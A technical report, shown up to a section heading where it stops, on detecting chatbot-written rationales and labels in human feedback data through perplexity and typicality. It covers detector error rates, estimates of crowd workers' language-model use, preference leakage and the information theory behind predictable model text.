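# Detecting model-written content in human feedback data through statistical typicality

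## What is human feedback data, and what does it mean for a text to be typical?

Human feedback data consists of texts and judgments that people produce to help developers train an AI model or measure how well it works. Much of it concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on web pages teaches a language model to write fluently but not which of two fluent answers a user would prefer, so developers pay people to write, rate and compare texts. Researchers call these people annotators, raters or crowd workers; this report uses "labellers" for all of them.

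The data is worth paying for only if people did the work. Some labellers have a language model do it instead and submit the output as their own, which contaminates the dataset. One family of methods for detecting this contamination relies on the fact that model output tends to be more predictable and less varied than human writing. How well these methods can work depends on how much text a labeller submits, which varies greatly between kinds of feedback.

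### What labellers leave behind

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA that has most of the usual parts of human feedback data. Each record starts with a prompt, meaning a user's request plus any earlier conversation, which the team took from archives of real chatbot use. Two different models each wrote a response. The team asked a labeller to score both responses from 1 to 5 on five scales (correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness) and to justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The labeller also chose a preference between −3, for a much better first response, and +3, for a much better second one, and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people did this independently for every record, and the team kept the three preferences that agreed best.

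That choice between responses is a preference label, and its main use is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. In the standard set-up, the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

and training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. Developers then tune the chatbot to produce responses with a high r, a procedure that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The labels never reach the chatbot directly. They set the yardstick, so if a language model picked some of them, the yardstick partly measures that model's taste.

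Researchers also use preference labels to test reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the MultiPref dataset, in which two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judge each pair of responses. It trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair and tested them against the majority verdict. It ignored ties, which made up about 26% of the labels.

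Numeric ratings have similar uses. A developer can train a reward model to predict them, or average them to grade a system. Even when no one cheats, the ratings can reflect both human and machine judgment. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's image-and-text model, describes labellers who compared several responses at once on a five-point scale, after the developers' latest reward models had provisionally ranked the responses to guide them.

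Rationales, the free-text explanations behind a rating or preference, were once used mainly to check that labellers were careful. They have since become training data too, because newer "generative" reward models write a critique before they give a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human critiques as a training signal for that written reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) trains on HelpSteer3 data and uses that dataset's validation split, including the rationales, as the human standard for judging a reward model's reasoning. If a model wrote some of the rationales in such a dataset, a reward model trained on them would learn from another model's reasoning that was labelled as human.

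Written demonstrations are answers that a labeller composes from scratch to show what the chatbot should have written. Developers train the chatbot to imitate these answers word by word before using any reward model. They can also set some aside as reference answers for evaluating a system. HelpSteer3-Preference has no written demonstrations.

These items give a text detector very different amounts of text to analyse. A demonstration or helpfulness justification usually provides a paragraph or more, and a preference explanation provides a sentence or two. A rating or preference label is a single number with no wording to analyse, and a choice among six options carries at most 2.6 bits of information. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) objects to using text detectors on multiple-choice work for this reason. *Who's Your Judge?*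 (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that labellers who evaluate model outputs typically have to submit only scores. Prompts are a mixed case, since some projects have labellers write them and others, like NVIDIA's, collect them from users.

The labeller does not write most of the text in a preference record. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, 17 disclosed models wrote the responses, which average 1,695 characters, so a detector that reads the whole record would mostly detect those models' text. Only the labeller's own fields are relevant, and they are short.

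### Surprisal, perplexity and typicality

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position a model gives every possible next token a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the fragment "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely continuation and "refrigerator" is not. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) writes it as

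S(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) = −log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.02 has 3.91. The perplexity of a text is e raised to the mean surprisal of its tokens, so predictable text has low perplexity.

Here are two invented texts of five tokens each.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
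|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| Text A, surprisal | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Text B, probability | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | | |
| Text B, surprisal | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 6.4 |

Text A's perplexity of 2.1 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. For Text B, the equivalent choice was among about six. Surprisal also varies less in Text A, where it stays between 0.51 and 0.92, than in Text B, where it jumps from 0.51 to 3.91 and back. Some detectors measure this variation instead of the average.

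Two tokens supply about three quarters of Text B's total surprisal. If the second word had been a more common one, with probability 0.4 instead of 0.02, and the other probabilities had stayed the same, perplexity would have been 3.5 instead of 6.4. A single unusual word, such as a product name or a typo, can determine the score of a one-sentence rationale but has little effect on the score of a long essay.

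A detector gets the probabilities from a scoring model, which is usually not the model that wrote the text, because nobody knows which model that was, or whether there was one. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the scoring model, and a poorly matched scoring model can make it useless for detection. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that the choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of statistic. With Qwen3-4B, two well-known detection statistics did no better than guessing.

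*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) defines typicality as how predictable a text is to a language model, regardless of who wrote it, and treats perplexity under any one outside scoring model as a rough proxy for it. Text A is more typical than Text B in this sense.

In detection research, "typical" mostly means low in surprisal, but information theory has an older, different sense of the word. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains that sense with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a mean surprisal of 0.51 per flip. But the coin's expected surprisal is 0.67 per flip, and nearly all the sequences that occur have a mean close to that, with around 60 heads. These are the typical sequences, and all heads is too predictable to be one of them. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies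 this sense to language with the hypothesis that human writers keep each word's surprisal near the expected value for its context.

Real texts are harder to separate than A and B. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and passages on the same topics from two small open models. At 200 tokens, the human passages had a higher mean surprisal, as expected, at 3.46 against 3.00 for the machine passages. These correspond to perplexities of about 32 and 20. But the standard deviation within each group was 0.42 to 0.46, about as large as the gap between the groups, so many human passages were more predictable than the average machine passage. When the passages were cut to their first 10 tokens, the gap nearly vanished, with means of 5.48 and 5.35 and standard deviations above 1.1.

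### Thresholds and error rates

A detector scores a text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of model-written items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human items that it flags. A laxer threshold raises both. The usual practice is to fix the FPR first, by collecting text that people certainly wrote and setting the threshold so that only 1% or 5% of it is flagged. This can work well on new text of the same kind. In the Kazakh tests, zero-shot detectors (which need no training on labelled examples) with a threshold set for a 1% FPR flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of unseen human passages, but they also missed much of the machine-written text.

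Machine-written text is much harder to detect when it is short. In Janga and Zhan's tests, with the false positive rate held near 5%, mean surprisal under GPT-2 detected 36.3% of machine-written passages at 200 tokens, 9.7% at 50 tokens and 3.7% at 10. The 10-token result is slightly worse than flagging one passage in twenty at random. The explanations that accompany HelpSteer3 preferences are 10 to 50 words long, or roughly 12 to 70 tokens, and at that length this statistic is close to useless on its own.

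Papers often report AUROC, a single number that avoids the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lax. *WaveDetect* (2026) equivalently describes it as the probability that a random model-written item gets a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be poor. The part of the curve with an FPR below 1% covers one hundredth of its width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught nothing at 1% FPR could in principle have an AUROC of 0.99. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) objects to AUROC because it gives equal weight to parts of the curve where the detector would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Measured results show the same problem. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) tested detectors on text that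 models wrote directly and on human text that models had rewritten. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) pooled seven writing tasks, some in several languages. All three detectors in the table are zero-shot.

| Detector and test | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, text a model wrote directly | 0.99 | 91% | Perrone and Romano |
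| Fast-DetectGPT, human text a model rewrote | 0.87 | 31% | Perrone and Romano |
| Binoculars, seven tasks pooled | 0.85 | 58% | Tufts and colleagues |
| LogRank, seven tasks pooled | 0.78 | 9% | Tufts and colleagues |

The AUROC is slightly higher in the second row than in the third, but the detector in the third row caught nearly twice the share of model text at the same false positive rate. The tests used different texts, so this does not show which detector is better. Across all their experiments, Tufts and colleagues found that AUROC tracked the TPR most closely at false positive rates of 40% to 60%. Those rates are far too high for feedback data. A set of 10,000 honest rationales would lose 100 at an FPR of 1% and about 5,000 at 50%.

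### From a score to an author

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes an essay into a detector, reads "98% AI-generated", and can't tell what the 98% is a percentage of. The article distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like from attributing it to the process that produced it. A perplexity score is evidence of resemblance to machine writing, but someone who wants to remove a labeller's work from a dataset, or withhold pay for it, needs to know who or what wrote the text.

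Smirnov puts the gap between the two into a formula. The right measure of evidence that a model wrote text x is a likelihood ratio,

Λ(x) = p(x | AI) / p(x | human)

and a perplexity score keeps only a stand-in for the top half. It registers that a model would readily have produced the text and ignores how readily a person would have. With feedback data the bottom half could be large. Labellers work from shared guidelines, answer the same question hundreds of times, and have every reason to write that "Response 1 is better because it is more detailed", a sentence that any scoring model would find easy to predict. Nor does high surprisal clear anyone, since a model's user can raise its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more frequent.

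Text A's perplexity of 2.1 is evidence that a model wrote it only to the extent that people doing the same job seldom write anything so predictable. The same is true of its evenness. Whether low surprisal or low variation shows that a model wrote an item of feedback depends on how labellers write, how models write when labellers use them, and how much text there is to compare.

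## How many labellers use language models, and what does it do to the data?

What we can conclude from a detector's score also depends on how common it is for labellers to use language models. Published estimates range from 1% to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted (people, submissions or single answers), where they recruited, and how they decided that someone had used a model. Nearly all the estimates come from crowd-work platforms, where people do short online tasks for small payments. The companies that collect feedback for AI developers have published very little.

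### Estimates from crowd work

The best-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. The task came from an older study, so they already had 128 summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a supervised detector, a classifier that learns from labelled examples, to tell the two apart. The detector was right 99% of the time on summaries of known origin.

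The team received 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The detector flagged 21 (46%) at a threshold of 50% probability and 15 (33%) at 98%, so the often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from one detector at two settings. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals around those figures together run from 20% to 61%. The team also logged keystrokes as a check. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector flagged none of them at its stricter setting. This test is weak because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still pass it about 24% of the time.

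About a month later, a larger team repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 33.3%, 35.2% or 35.4% of the summaries were model-written, depending on how the detector's probabilities are converted into a rate. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries into which workers had pasted text and 9% of the rest. Those 9% might be model output that workers retyped, or false alarms. If they were all false alarms, and the false-alarm rate was the same for pasted summaries, the true rate would be about 27%.

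Both studies used a task chosen partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so their figures are weak evidence about tasks in general.

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 Prolific users, and 34% reported using a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. About a quarter of participants did so sometimes, and fewer than 10% very frequently (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). The 34% therefore includes everyone who had ever done it, and the share of answers written with a model's help must be much lower. Workers also under-report their use. In a second Prolific experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, strict behavioural signs identified 31 of 720 workers as model users, and only 11 of them admitted it.

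The rate of suspected model use can vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 participants on each and identical entry requirements. It counted participants as suspected model users if they both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using a model. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The study had no independent proof that any answer came from a model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

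*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use from chat logs rather than text detectors or self-reports. The participants were 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to donate their chat histories and Prolific submission records. If a worker had messaged ChatGPT between the start and end of a task, another language model read the exchange and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of the answer. It judged that ChatGPT had done so for 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions (1.00%) made from December 2022 to February 2026. The rate showed no detectable increase over that period.

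Even so, about 68% of these workers had used a language model at least once, in records that averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Twenty-one heavy users, 5% of the group, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%.

The 1% figure may be too low because 76.5% of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the team did not collect. Or it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group was a regular ChatGPT user. The model used to check the exchanges also made mistakes, with its results matching a human reader's on 88 of 100 sampled submissions. None of these problems seems large enough for the true figure to be 35%. The finding is still compatible with the older ones if workers reserve chatbots for tasks like summarisation.

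Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI on a study. Other participants were given a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Comparing the average count for lists with and without a statement about AI use gave an estimate of 14.2%, without revealing any individual's answer. The workers who donated histories were more experienced and used ChatGPT more, so the survey shouldn't be expected to match the 68% figure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people forget or hide occasional use.

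| Source | Setting | What the figure counts | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summaries | Trained detector | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, 2023 | Summaries | Trained detector | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, via Zulkey | Prolific | People who ever used a model on open-ended questions | Self-report | 34% |
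| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Participants in one survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Participants in one survey | Pasting and self-report | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2026 | People who ever used AI on a study | Self-report, direct and indirect | 11–14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever used it on a study | Chat histories | 68% |
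| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions by those users | Chat histories | 1% |

The estimates in the first two rows inherit the detector's errors. If a share π of items is model-written, the share that a detector flags is

flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 34.8% of items when the true rate is 35%, because it misses about as many model texts as it wrongly flags human ones. When the true rate is 1%, it flags 5.9%, and most of those are false alarms. An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the equation for π, as the Prolific team did to get its 35.4% figure. But the team estimated the error rates on its training data, in which the human examples all predate ChatGPT, so they may not hold for today's workers. A detector of ordinary quality can therefore show that contamination is heavy, but it can't distinguish 1%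 from 3%.

### People paid to train AI models

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had observed model use in their data, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These researchers' work overlaps with feedback collection, since 58 of the 100 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models.

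These are shares of researchers. One suspicious answer among thousands is enough for a "yes", and a researcher who never looked would say "no". People who worry about the problem were also more likely to respond. (Nine of the 155 disclosed that they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

The closest evidence on commercial feedback work comes from journalism. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, where people rate and critique ChatGPT's responses. According to one document, more than ten thousand people worked on such projects. Two of the three contractors said employers had dismissed people for using AI, and one called it the surest way to lose the job. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter that referred to problems with the "authenticity"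 of the work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects". It said it invests heavily in systems to detect misuse, and that when it confirms an expert has used AI for a task, "we immediately remove them from the project". Mercor did not say in the statement how many people it had removed.

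An older case involves Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained, reports that contributors flooded one programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, the spam included "GPT-generated thought processes", gibberish and false information. Many of the contributors were reportedly still paid.

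So the practice exists in commercial feedback work, but how common it is remains unknown. Dismissals include only the people their employers caught, and no one appears to have published a rate for paid preference labelling. Most estimates from crowd work concern written text, not ratings or preferences.

The chat histories show what workers asked ChatGPT to do, even when none of its text appears in their submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers had help with choices, ratings or other answers from a limited set in 52.6% of the assisted submissions. In 55.1%, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, so some workers do hand over their judgments. These percentages can't be converted into a rate of ChatGPT use in rating tasks, because the team did not determine how many of the other 705,830 submissions asked for ratings.

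We can only guess whether feedback work has more or less contamination than Prolific. Longer and better-paid Prolific submissions were more likely to be AI-assisted, and a HelpSteer3 comparison, which includes several written justifications, is closer to those than to a two-minute poll. But feedback work also has contracts and reviewers, which should discourage assistance. On Prolific, researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions on which they made a decision, including all 60 from studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI.

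### What contamination does to the data

Contamination doesn't necessarily lower the quality of a text. In the Prolific summarisation study, the summaries that the detector flagged kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31.2% for the others. Earlier work found that this measure tracks human judgments of quality. A developer who wants good summaries might therefore prefer the contaminated ones, but they don't show how people summarise, and contaminated comparisons don't show which of two answers people like.

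One apparent effect of language model use is less varied data. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, summaries flagged as model-written scored 45.6% on a standard measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. Part of that gap could be an artefact, because a detector that has learned what ChatGPT's summaries have in common will select summaries that resemble one another. Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by sorting participants mainly on their pasting behaviour. They still found that suspected model answers were closer to one another in meaning than the other answers were, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The suspected answers contained more themes each, but only 11.1% of them expressed a wish to have the data deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. However, 41 of the 46 suspected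 users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so some of the difference may be between two groups of people. Because the two studies have different weaknesses and both found less variety in suspected model text, at least some of the effect is probably real.

Uniform answers could be a particular problem in preference data, because developers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of quality, as NVIDIA's team did with HelpSteer3. If two labellers ask the same chatbot to judge the same comparison, they will tend to submit the same choice. A filter for agreement would then keep their labels and discard the label of an honest labeller who disagreed.

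A model-written rationale does not prove that a model also chose the label. In the drone survey, 67.4% of suspected model users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though all three leading chatbots tested answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants had a chatbot write the open-ended answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. In feedback data, that behaviour would attach a fluent explanation to a more or less random preference. Labellers can also give bad labels without using a chatbot. A fourth contractor told Cox about choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst response, to sabotage training.

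When a model chooses the label, its biases enter the data. Among other biases, model judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and they can also favour text from models that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Two students then answered the same benchmark questions, and each student's teacher took a turn as judge.

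If each judge awards its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each student averages 50% over the two judges. Its own teacher's figure is a fifth higher than that average, so their preference leakage score is 20%. With no favouritism, the score would be 0. For students built on the model Mistral-7B, the bias was strong for two pairs of teachers (23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini) and absent for the third (−0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama).

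Those students learned from whole answers, which corresponds to contaminated demonstrations. To imitate contaminated preference labels, Li and colleagues first trained students on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between paired responses. They trained the students on those choices with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. The score was only 5.2%, which in an evenly balanced contest means that each judge gives its own student about 53% of the wins. This may not be distinguishable from noise, since students that were shown four example answers, but not trained on them, scored −2.7%. On this evidence, training on a model's text transfers its preferences much more readily than training on its choices, so a developer worried about this bias should check the demonstrations first.

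Li and colleagues also mixed model-written and human answers in different proportions. Leakage grew with the share of model-written answers and had no clear threshold, but the smallest share they tested was 10%, well above the rate in the Prolific histories. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, where developers most need people.

A developer who knows which model made the data can avoid much of this by choosing a judge unrelated to that model. When labellers use chatbots without disclosing it, the developer can't do this because it doesn't know which chatbots they used.

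Contamination can also make evaluation circular, because some of the human labels used to test a reward model or model judge may have come from that same model. Suppose a model agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, and labellers copied 20% of the labels from it. If the model always gives the same answer to the same comparison, its measured agreement will be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, six points above its real agreement with people. The overestimate would usually be smaller in practice, since labellers use different chatbots and chatbots do not always repeat themselves.

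Labellers who do the task themselves can still adopt a model's answers if they see them. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts annotated transcripts by topic, with or without seeing a language model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model averaged 71.5% with the suggestions and 43.9% without them. The model would therefore look much more accurate if it were judged against the assisted annotations instead of the unassisted ones.

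The damage done by a given rate of model use depends on the task. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% assistance shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is what simple dilution would produce. In another, 4.4% assistance inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. The damage also depends on how concentrated the contamination is. If a few labellers produce most of it, as on Prolific, a part of the dataset that depends on them, such as one language or specialist subject, could be mostly model-made while the overall rate stays near 1%.

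### Model use that the developer planned

Some developers let labellers consult models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs using human and machine labour. Their annotators could use search engines, leading chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a model run code and verify the result. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model, and they remained responsible for the final judgment. The team says it still considers this "human annotation".

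It also recorded where the labels came from. People assigned the "gold" labels under these rules, and the team used those labels to check its reward models. Several language models assigned the "silver" labels, working from human-labelled examples, and the team combined their verdicts to limit the bias of any one model. The reward models were trained on these silver labels. In a later stage, models labelled and filtered data with no human involvement. The largest resulting reward model beat every earlier open one on all seven benchmarks the team used. Preference data can evidently contain many machine judgments and still produce a good reward model, at least when the developers choose the models and have human labels to check them against.

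Even when annotators are allowed to use a chatbot, those who read its opinion before deciding may drift towards it, as the experts in *The LLM Effect* did. The gold labels could then be somewhat less independent of the silver ones than readers might expect from the name. But anyone who uses the data knows about this risk and can allow for it.

Researchers disagree about when crowd workers may use language models. Of the 120 who answered a question about this in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 said it is never acceptable. Half described cases where it could be partly acceptable, most often for correcting grammar or polishing an answer whose content was the worker's own. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also warns against equating model use with cheating, and asks whether spellchecked text should count as synthetic.

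A text detector doesn't take these rules into account. It may give the same score to an explanation that a chatbot invented and one that a chatbot tidied up after the labeller had compared the two responses and formed a view. Both labellers would be in breach of Mercor's contracts, but the second might not have broken Skywork's rules.

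## Why is model output more predictable than human writing?

A common explanation for the predictability of model text is that language models "maximise likelihood". Basani and Chen (2025) make this argument in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* to support DivEye, a detector that measures how surprisal varies within a text. They claim that, as a consequence of how models learn, the mean surprisal of a model's own text under that model is no higher than that of human text.

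Chatbot output is more predictable than human writing, mostly because of decoding settings that make unlikely tokens rarer and the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier training on human text does not push a model towards predictable writing.

### What training maximises

Training does maximise a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of text that people wrote. Call the distribution of human text p and the model's distribution q. The mean surprisal of human text under the model is

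H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of human writing, or how surprising it would be even to a perfect predictor. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from the model's errors. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training can't change H(p), so it can only shrink the divergence, and the ideal model is exactly as varied as people are. A model that put all its probability on the most likely word would do terribly, because every other word that people used would have infinite surprisal.

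Generating text is a separate step, in which the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If it uses those probabilities unaltered (temperature 1), the mean surprisal of the output under the model is the model's own entropy, H(q). This is not the likeliest text the model could produce. The gap between human and model text is therefore

H(p) − H(q) + KL(p‖q)

The gap is zero for a perfect model. It is usually positive for the chatbots people use, but it can be negative if the model spreads its probabilities more widely than people spread their choices. Basani and Chen's inequality is an observed pattern, not a theorem.

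Suppose a model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Text sampled from the model then has a mean surprisal of 0.90 nats, which is the entropy of that distribution. If people choose the same words with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their text has a mean surprisal of 1.26 nats under the model, so the model's text is more predictable. But human text would be more predictable, at 0.70 nats, if those probabilities were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Feedback work could resemble this second case, because shared guidelines and stock phrases lower the entropy of people's word choices.

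Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this gap in 19 base models, which are trained to predict text but not tuned as assistants. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and let it continue at temperature 1. They then compared the entropy of its continuations with its mean surprisal on the human-written ones. The models' entropy was much higher, the opposite of what the inequality predicts.

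The likely reason is that errors accumulate. Eventually the software draws a rare token that hardly ever appeared in such a context in the model's training data. The model's next predictions are then less certain, which makes further odd tokens more likely. Human text had roughly constant surprisal from start to finish, while the models' entropy started near that level and climbed. A two-sentence rationale would end before much of this could happen. Larger models were little better on prose. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at a typical rate of improvement, cutting the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

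*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported the same climb in GPT-2 and in an older kind of network. A low training loss does not rule out the climb. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses a bound on the gap that loosens as texts get longer. For texts of T tokens, the bound allows a model with an average error per token as small as 1/T to have any entropy at all.

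Individual texts stay close to these averages if they are long enough. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that as a model generates a longer text, the text's mean surprisal under that model converges to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. Someone with the generating model could therefore treat a departure from this entropy in either direction as a sign that the text came from elsewhere.

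### When a different model does the scoring

A detector usually scores text with some other model, r, and this adds a term to the gap:

H(p) − H(q) + KL(p‖r) − KL(q‖r)

The last divergence measures how badly the scoring model predicts the generating model, and it makes detection harder. In the example above, people chose the three words with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the scoring model assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same generated text has a mean surprisal of 1.40 and the same human text 1.21, so the human text looks more machine-like.

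Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on comparable topics. The GPT-4-Turbo essays clustered at lower mean surprisal and varied less. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for a well-known chatbot under a common scoring model. But the result doesn't test their inequality as stated, or show that likelihood training causes the pattern, because GPT-2 didn't write the essays and GPT-4-Turbo is a tuned assistant.

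### What decoding settings remove

Temperature changes the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 therefore favours tokens that were already likely. Other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. Here is what some of these settings do to the words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

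| Setting | Probabilities after the change | Mean surprisal under the original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest word | 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.74 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.09 |

If people chose exactly as the model predicts, their text would also score 0.90. Decoding settings alone can therefore make model text more predictable than human text, even when the model's probabilities match human writing exactly.

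Developers use these settings because text sampled from a base model without them tends to drift into nonsense. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered the entropy of base models, as intended, but also made them worse at predicting human text. Both changes make model output more predictable relative to human writing, and detectors rely on that difference.

Raising the temperature increases surprisal, which can mislead a detector, but it does not restore human variety. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the candidates for a single next token in a story, had the model complete the text from each one, and used another model to judge whether the result made sense. A few sensible tokens held most of the probability. Below them was a long tail of sensible and senseless tokens mixed together, so no cut-off could separate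 them. A higher temperature moved probability away from the top few tokens, and much of it went to senseless ones.

Across 14 models, they conclude that this shape limits variety, rather than any particular sampling method. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city.

### What tuning does

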